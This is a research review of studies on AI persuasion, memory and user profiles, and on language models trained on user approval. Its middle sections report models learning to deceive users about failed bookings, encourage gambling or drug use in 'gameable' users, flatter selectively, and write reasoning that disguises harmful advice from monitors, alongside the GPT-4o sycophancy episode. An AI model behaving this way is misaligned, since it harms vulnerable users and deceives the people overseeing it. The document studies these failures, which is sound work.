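Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and attitudes in *Sensed but Not Told*, and gave the model physiological data, a very different kind of personal information. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received figures at every turn showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had just varied. The researchers told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants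 learned about the sensing only halfway through.

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with it and 2.33 without it. Over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing, on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, while its effect on opinions showed no clear change. Telling people about hidden adaptation may therefore change how they judge it more than how it affects them. But participants were always told at the midpoint, so the order of the conversations could also explain the lower ratings.

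The effect looks large compared with those of age, party or personality, but the signals may not be the cause, because the model with sensing received extra instructions as well as extra data. The data did affect what it wrote. In a preliminary test, judges detected emotional adaptation in nearly all of its replies when it had both the data and the instructions, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. But Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the data had to be accurate, which they could have done by giving the model another person's heart rate. They also found that 68% of replies with sensing contained a question mark, against 92% without, so a more assertive style might explain much of the persuasion. The study had only 24 participants, recruited through a university, and the true effect could be much smaller.

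### Beating experts without a profile

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were told to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. The study bears on how much persuasion is possible without personal information, because its description of the method mentions no profile or other personal data for the models to use.

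On ten British policy questions, the models moved people by about 13 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Many of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, which was 4.1 points less than the AI's in the same experiment.

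The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can deliver. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages as short and slow as a debater's, they made about 12 and were as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also reduced everything else a longer message can contain, so the number of claims may not fully explain the advantage. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

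The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on methods that depend on understanding the listener (stories, the other person's values or open questions) than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. The AI's advantage also held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers compared, which is roughly what one would expect if the same approach works on most people.

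In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The models' advantage here extended to behaviour, which matters because Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

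If newer models can beat world-champion debaters without a profile, GPT-4's debate wins over ordinary people with one are weak evidence that the profile helped. Models also differ in general persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

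Hackenburg and colleagues have not released most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed could be used to train persuasive models.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore has limited lasting influence, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly.

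### Five days of advice

The relationship-advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether personal information matters more over repeated conversations. Its 992 participants talked to a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, on subjects such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. For one group, the model had a memory made up of summaries of all their earlier sessions. For another, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and circumstances. For a control group, it had neither.

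The table shows how the two personalised groups differed from the control group. Each row has its own scale, and an asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance when its test is considered on its own.

| Outcome | Memory | Questionnaire profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, average over the five days | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Willingness to follow its advice after the first day | −0.34* | −0.39* |
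| Impossible suggestions accepted at the end | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted at the end | +0.48* | +0.28 |

The researchers measured over-reliance by asking participants at the end of the study to judge the AI's ideas for unusual uses of a household object. Participants believed that part of their pay depended on putting forward plausible ideas. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible ideas than the control group. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible ideas on average, which might mean greater trust, but accepting a plausible idea is hardly a mistake. This result and those on following advice were exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests.

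The drop in willingness to follow advice is odd, because the memory group's model had no memories yet on the first day. But it had the same instructions for personalising its answers as the questionnaire group's model, and those may have put people off, perhaps by making the model sound presumptuous. Willingness rose in every group over the following days. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which made up about half of its deficit by the fifth day.

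The most important result for the long run is that people's disclosures increased faster with memory. The number per conversation rose by 0.25 a day with memory and by 0.16 without any personal information. When asked, the memory group didn't report having shared more than the others. Memory may therefore lead people to share more of the information it depends on without noticing. This is one step in the loop that Li and colleagues fear, in which agreeable replies bring a user back and the disclosures accumulate. The disclosure result is also exploratory, and the difference over five days is less than half a disclosure per conversation.

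Personalisation also affected people outside the chat. After the study, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other humans for advice, while the questionnaire group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using survey answers seems more like a machine than one that remembers past conversations, and so is less of a substitute for a friend. If that is right, the form in which a model holds information about someone could matter as much as the amount.

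Kirk and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results in a longer-term randomised trial. They mainly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, but also whether it could see earlier chats. Relationship-seeking had some effect on attachment. Access to earlier chats didn't make the chatbot more appealing or change people's social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool.

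Neither trial tested a model that was set up to change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model in all three groups not to escalate the emotional content of conversations, because it had sometimes done so in a pilot with 119 people. A company that rewarded its model for return visits might have no reason to add such an instruction.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), tests whether a chatbot can change people's political views over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

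The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

The most likely reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It had to wait until they discussed economic policy, which people rarely do when they are getting help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. In an openly persuasive conversation, a person encounters arguments throughout. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force users into such conversations, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared in the real world.

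This is reassuring about politics but less so about personal advice. The experiment on covert persuasion measured what a chatbot can do with a subject its users don't care to discuss, but people are most likely to keep talking about their own lives. The woman with the difficult sister brings up the quarrel herself, describes it at length and asks what to do, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening or disguise the subject. People also seem to act on such advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

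### A long history and a reward for results

None of these studies combined detailed knowledge of a person with training on later outcomes, the combination that would make personal information most dangerous or most useful. Most profiles contained a few demographic facts or personality traits. The models that could see earlier chats were not used to change anyone's mind, and the eight-week trial concerned a single policy. Researchers instructed the models to persuade or advise but did not train them on what happened to the same people weeks later.

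A system that had months of the woman's real history and was rewarded for results might learn that she is more receptive on Sunday evenings, or that she agrees to anything after an apology and regrets it the next day. If it were rewarded for changing views on a particular subject, it could also learn to raise that subject itself, rather than wait for it to come up as the covert chatbot did. The effect of one conversation fades over several months, but a system in daily contact could keep renewing it.

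There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Long conversation histories contain a lot of irrelevant and outdated material, and people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too well, as participants in the advice trial perhaps did on their first day. If most people respond to the same arguments, as the political studies suggest, even a perfect profile would add little to a good generic argument.

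An experiment could separate these possibilities by having an assistant help participants with a goal they had chosen, such as saving money or exercising more. Participants would already have a long chat history, and each would use one of four versions of the assistant, with or without access to that history and with or without training on which earlier advice had led people to act. The training data would have to come from other users. After six months, researchers would check participants' bank balances or step counts and ask whether they still wanted what the assistant had helped them do.

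## What models learn when trained on users' approval

Ordinary chat logs rarely show whether a conversation changed somebody's mind, but they record signs of approval. Users press thumbs-up buttons, add heart reactions or come back the next day, and a company can turn any of these into a reward without running an experiment on persuasion. People often approve of an answer because it helped them, but sometimes because it flattered them or hid bad news, and a reward based on approval is the same in either case.

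### Why it pays to tell users apart

A gameable user is someone who gives positive feedback in response to harmful tactics such as flattery or deception. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable, and that they and the other 98% reward its answers as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Users | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gameable users (2%) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

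A model that is honest with everybody earns 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 on average, while one that flatters everybody earns 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.312. Honesty is therefore better if the model can't tell users apart. But a model that flatters only the gameable users and is honest with the rest earns more than either, with an average of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

The gain over honesty is only 0.014, so a company that compares average ratings might not notice it. The model can still learn to flatter gameable users, because flattery raises the reward by 0.7 in each conversation with one. If gameable users were rarer, the model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the gain in each of those conversations would still be 0.7.

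The model also has to recognise gameable users from clues. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is gameable, given those clues, flattery pays when

$$0.9p+0.3(1-p)>0.2p+0.8(1-p)$$

This is true when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%. If only 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 35 times as common among them as among other users to raise *p* that far. Saying "I always do what you tell me" might be such a clue, but a slightly needy tone probably wouldn't be. If half of all users are gameable, flattering everybody earns more than honesty even without any clues (0.6 versus 0.5).

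Rewarding approval therefore also rewards user modelling, at least the kind that helps to win approval.

### Changing the person who approves

This arithmetic assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but a system can also score higher by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that scores well when it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with moderate views. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs.

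A system won't necessarily act on such an incentive. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program could reduce its later errors by making a bad prediction that made future targets easier to predict. Ordinary training didn't teach the program to do this. When the researchers kept the same goal but trained many copies in parallel, regularly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs often did learn it.

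Most chatbot training scores one answer or a short conversation, so it does little to reward a model for changing people over months. However, a company that releases successive versions and keeps those that raise engagement, as Meta did with its AI characters, could end up favouring a version that changes what users want, even if no single training step rewarded this. The evidence for such an effect comes from toy problems and a simulated recommender. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent it by repeatedly moving each learner to a different environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the toy problems but not in the recommender.

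Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. In a simplified version, a system that learns from people's reactions as they occur maximises

$$U=r(a_1,\theta_1)+r(a_2,\theta_2)+\dots+r(a_n,\theta_n)$$

Here *a*₁ is the system's first action, *a*₂ its second, and so on for *n* actions. Each θ is the person's state of mind at the time of an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *r* is the score that a person in that state of mind gives the action. The system's earlier actions can affect the person's later states of mind, so it can raise the total by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores.

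In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. His total after three steps is +100, and over any period longer than two steps the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

One alternative is to score everything by the person's original preferences. This removes the reward for converting Bob, but if he believes in conspiracies at the start, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. A developer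 has to decide which version of a person to please. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might want sympathy tonight but wish, a year later, that the chatbot had pressed her to phone her sister.

### A training loop built on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn such tactics from approval alone. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that takes single answers labelled good or bad and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. KTO suits the feedback companies receive, because a user who presses thumbs-down has usually seen only one answer, and direct preference optimisation needs pairs.

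In each round of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice.

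There were four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants support for continuing | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its harms |
| Booking assistance | Wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the failure, or cast doubt on the plan |
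| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Asks about politics in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had safety training and behaved well except in some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her workplace. The trained model called this a clever plan and told her how to hide it. The behaviour also spread between settings. When the researchers gave booking tasks to the model trained on action advice, it consistently lied about the bookings.

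Training selected whatever behaviour raised the ratings, without anyone telling the model to manipulate people. The results are therefore a good example of manipulation in Klenk's sense, where the means of influence are chosen without regard to giving people reasons.

### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

In those experiments every user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, since users can't see that the tool failed, but much less so for therapy, where many people would reward a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. They gave the model notes on each user, like those a memory feature might provide. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made independent decisions.

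Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned the 0.802 strategy from the arithmetic above, encouraging harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The harm to gameable users showed little sign of diminishing as the group got smaller.

The method may have made it easier to learn from the minority of users who were gameable. If these users gave the highest ratings, they could make up almost a third of the top-rated sixteenth while being only 2% of the total. Real feedback could have a similar bias, because few people rate answers and frequent raters count for more.

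An obvious objection is that notes describing a user as gullible practically tell the model whom to exploit. The researchers tried four alternatives, with half of the users gameable in each case:

- They removed the notes but left fairly clear hints in the user's message. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes.
- They removed the notes and made the hints subtle. The model struggled to tell users apart after one turn but had no trouble after two.
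- They gave both groups identical openings, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the difference. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
- They kept the notes, but the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model again learned faster than with notes about gullibility.

The researchers suggest that a label like "gullible" may make a model more careful at first, which slows its discovery of the harmful strategy. The colour experiment shows that the model can use any marker that predicts the reward and doesn't need to understand why a group is vulnerable.

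These experiments answer much of the objection, but they don't show that a model could find a 2% minority without notes. When half of the users are gameable, weak clues are enough. The 75% and 20% in the third experiment differ by a factor of less than four. With the invented rewards above, a clue of that strength would be far too weak for flattery to increase the average reward if only 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues also expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

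### Reasoning that fits the reward

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering. In one example, a man has gone three days without methamphetamine and is struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model planned to recommend a small dose and wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to remind him of the consequences and help him get through the week without the drug.

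Openly harmful motives like the one in that quotation were rare. The model's reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. Yet when the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, its answer was no. They call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. They trained the model without written reasoning, so rewarding its answers alone was enough to distort the reasoning it wrote afterwards.

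The examples don't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers used an extreme prompt that made the model repeatedly look for deeper motives. But if a model's reasoning describes harmful advice as kindness, a developer who checks that reasoning for bad intentions could easily miss the problem.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

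Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour declined only slightly.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, guided by a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version instead used harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best, and harm remained in most settings.

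In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller will eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never learn that a question about the weather hid a software error. The filter had access to the record of the tool's failure and explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still let these replies through.

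Filtering failed in two ways. The filter missed subtle manipulation in bookings and action advice. It removed much of the harmful material in therapy and politics, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. If users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two acceptable answers, a model can apparently become more and more indulgent until its answers are no longer acceptable.

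Two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and the harmful models often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the scores of therapy models that were still harmful to gameable users. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so finding harm confined to a small group requires tests designed for that purpose.

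### Larger models and other training methods

Harmful behaviour also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as their main model. But these experiments didn't test whether a larger model would confine the harm to 2% of users.

In a follow-up study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used three of the same settings to train a larger set of 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. The researchers measured targeting directly, as how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others. The table shows how this gap correlates with model size, on a scale from −1 to 1.

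| Setting | Correlation between size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models therefore targeted gameable users less in therapy but more in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlation approached the one in therapy only when the researchers also stated users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting signs in a user's writing that they want validation. This is the clearest experimental sign that approval training can lead models to use a general skill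 at reading people to target gameable users.

The training method also affects how harmful models become. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt and compared them, so training could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a much larger pool of conversations, where one rare harmful answer could have more influence. With the five-answer method, safety training protected some models in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm.

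But the protection could fail. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harm for the first half of its training, then became more harmful than the two smallest models in its family. Its answers before training did not predict this change.

None of the 11 models is newer than those in the original study, and all are far smaller than today's frontier models. Size had opposite effects in different settings, so the results can't simply be extrapolated to frontier models.

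### Do real users reward harmful answers?

The biggest weakness of both studies is that language models played the users. Some details were also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice scenario, users who did something harmful enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a second language model often disagreed with the one they used to predict users' satisfaction.

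Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users needs to behave this way. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that worked on people in general. Users reveal much more about themselves, which should make them easier to exploit.

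Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

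In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft arrived would not reflect that regret.

So some real users seem to reward potentially harmful answers, which matches the assumption in the simulations. But the comparison is observational, and the risky conversations were more often about relationships and other personal matters, which people might rate more generously whatever the chatbot says. The study also didn't train a model on these ratings, so it can't show what a model would learn from them.

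### Companion chatbots and the GPT-4o update

Companies began training on engagement before researchers ran these simulations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research trained its companion chatbots to keep people talking. Williams and colleagues point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to train on user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Chai's platform. Williams and colleagues think the published screenshots look like the behaviour in their experiments, and suggest that engagement training might have caused the chatbot's behaviour. This is plausible, but one case can't separate the effect of the training from that of weak safeguards, or show whether the chatbot treated this man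 differently from other users.

More is known about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o because OpenAI published its own account. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and the other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

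The update also generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it. None of the tests that decided the launch specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the new signal had trained the model to increase. The model was therefore likely to score well whether its answers had become more helpful or merely more flattering.

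OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

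The episode shows that rewarding a widely used model for users' approval can help make it more sycophantic, although OpenAI hasn't published a test of the new signal alone. It provides little evidence about targeting, because the account describes the model's overall behaviour and doesn't compare users. OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the release, but it would have been much less noticeable if the model had flattered only 2% of its users.

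### Hearts and goodbyes

Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would press thumbs-up, but found it too easy to game as a direct reward for Meta's AI characters. Users often skip the button when a character asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. And they use it more for some activities than others, so the predictor can be accurate by recognising the activity, without assessing the quality of the reply.

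Another Meta team did train directly on approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people could add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving this reward no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight. They also trained all three with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

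| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training changed what real users did, but hearts were so rare that a 28% increase meant only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

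The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with a high weight on user approval sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. It had learned to do this because people often add a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

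None of this required the model to know anything about the user, since cheerfulness and goodbyes appeal to many people. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people reveal the most about themselves. The reward model could also read up to ten earlier turns of each conversation, so it could have learned that different people respond to different things. Han and colleagues broke down their results by conversation topic but not by type of user, so we can't tell whether any of the extra hearts came from treating particular people differently.

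## How memory and user profiles change a model's agreement with its user

Training on users' approval is one way to make a model agree too much. Giving a model a user's profile or old chats may also make it more agreeable, even if its weights never change. Many developers also use an AI judge to score answers during training, and the judge's instructions may reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured all three influences in the same way.

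### When agreement is a fault

The Meta team counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim doesn't deserve it. The woman in the running example might say that she has looked after her mother alone since March, which a chatbot can't check but has no reason to dispute. If she concludes that her whole family is plotting against her, the chatbot should at least question the idea.

An AI grader applies the rule in two steps. It first labels each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then scores the response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and flags the response if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. A response can be flagged even if it never tells the user they are right, for example if it drafts a letter based on a false premise and doesn't mention the problem.

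Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses themselves. The grader flagged all 131 that most of them considered inappropriate, but also 24 of the 168 they considered acceptable. Its absolute rates are therefore probably too high, though this matters less for comparisons between conditions. The rule also needs a standard for what is true or reasonable, so it leaves out much ordinary advice, such as whether the woman should phone her sister.

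### What people prefer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first applied the grader to three public collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. On the Chatbot Arena website, users vote between two models' answers. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. In the table, each gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement alone.

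| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred agreeable answers, but often because the user was right. Preferred answers were also less likely to contradict users wrongly, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

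The gap varied widely around these averages, however. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When Arena users were wrong but seemed open to correction, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A company that trained on its own users' votes would probably get data more like Chatbot Arena's than like the other two. Quarrels between sisters are a relationship topic, where Arena's voters rewarded unwarranted agreement.

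### How training can amplify a small preference

The Meta team examined these votes but didn't train a model on them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically what training would do. They assume an idealised form of RLHF, which favours answers with high rewards but keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability *p* and otherwise corrects it. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

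$$\Delta=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the agreeing answers the starting model might give, and *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. *r* is the reward for an answer, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Agreement increases exactly when *m*₁ exceeds *m*₀.

Training makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers the model would already give, those that agree with the user tend to score higher than corrections. Only the average scores matter when training optimizes weakly for the score, but the highest scores matter most when it optimizes strongly, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

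Suppose a model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and training gives each agreeing answer a reward of 1 and each correction a reward of 0.5. Agreement rises to 29% if β is 1 and to 53% if β is 3. If the model had started at 1% agreement, the same training would have raised it to only 1.6% with β at 1 and 4.3% with β at 3. Training therefore adds much less agreement when the model already corrects the user almost every time.

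Shapira and colleagues also trace the rewards back to human votes. A standard reward model converts votes into scores using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For example, voters might prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, unusually well-put correction only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the corrections get the higher reward on average, even though the agreeing answer usually beats nine of the ten. Counting which kind of answer usually wins can therefore be misleading about what a model will learn.

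The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

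This is more consistent with the Meta results than it may seem. A reward that favors agreement only slightly on average can still score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them in many cases, and training pushes the model to agree in those cases. Training can also make the model more honest where corrections score higher.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception will reward answers that repeat it. Chatbot users play both roles when they rate their own conversations, as they did for the ratings used in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

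### What an AI judge is told to value

To test the influence of grading, the Meta team started with 3,602 values drawn from a study of 308,210 real conversations between people and AI. They picked 20 that were especially likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote instructions for judging answers by each value, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. For social harmony, it instructed the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

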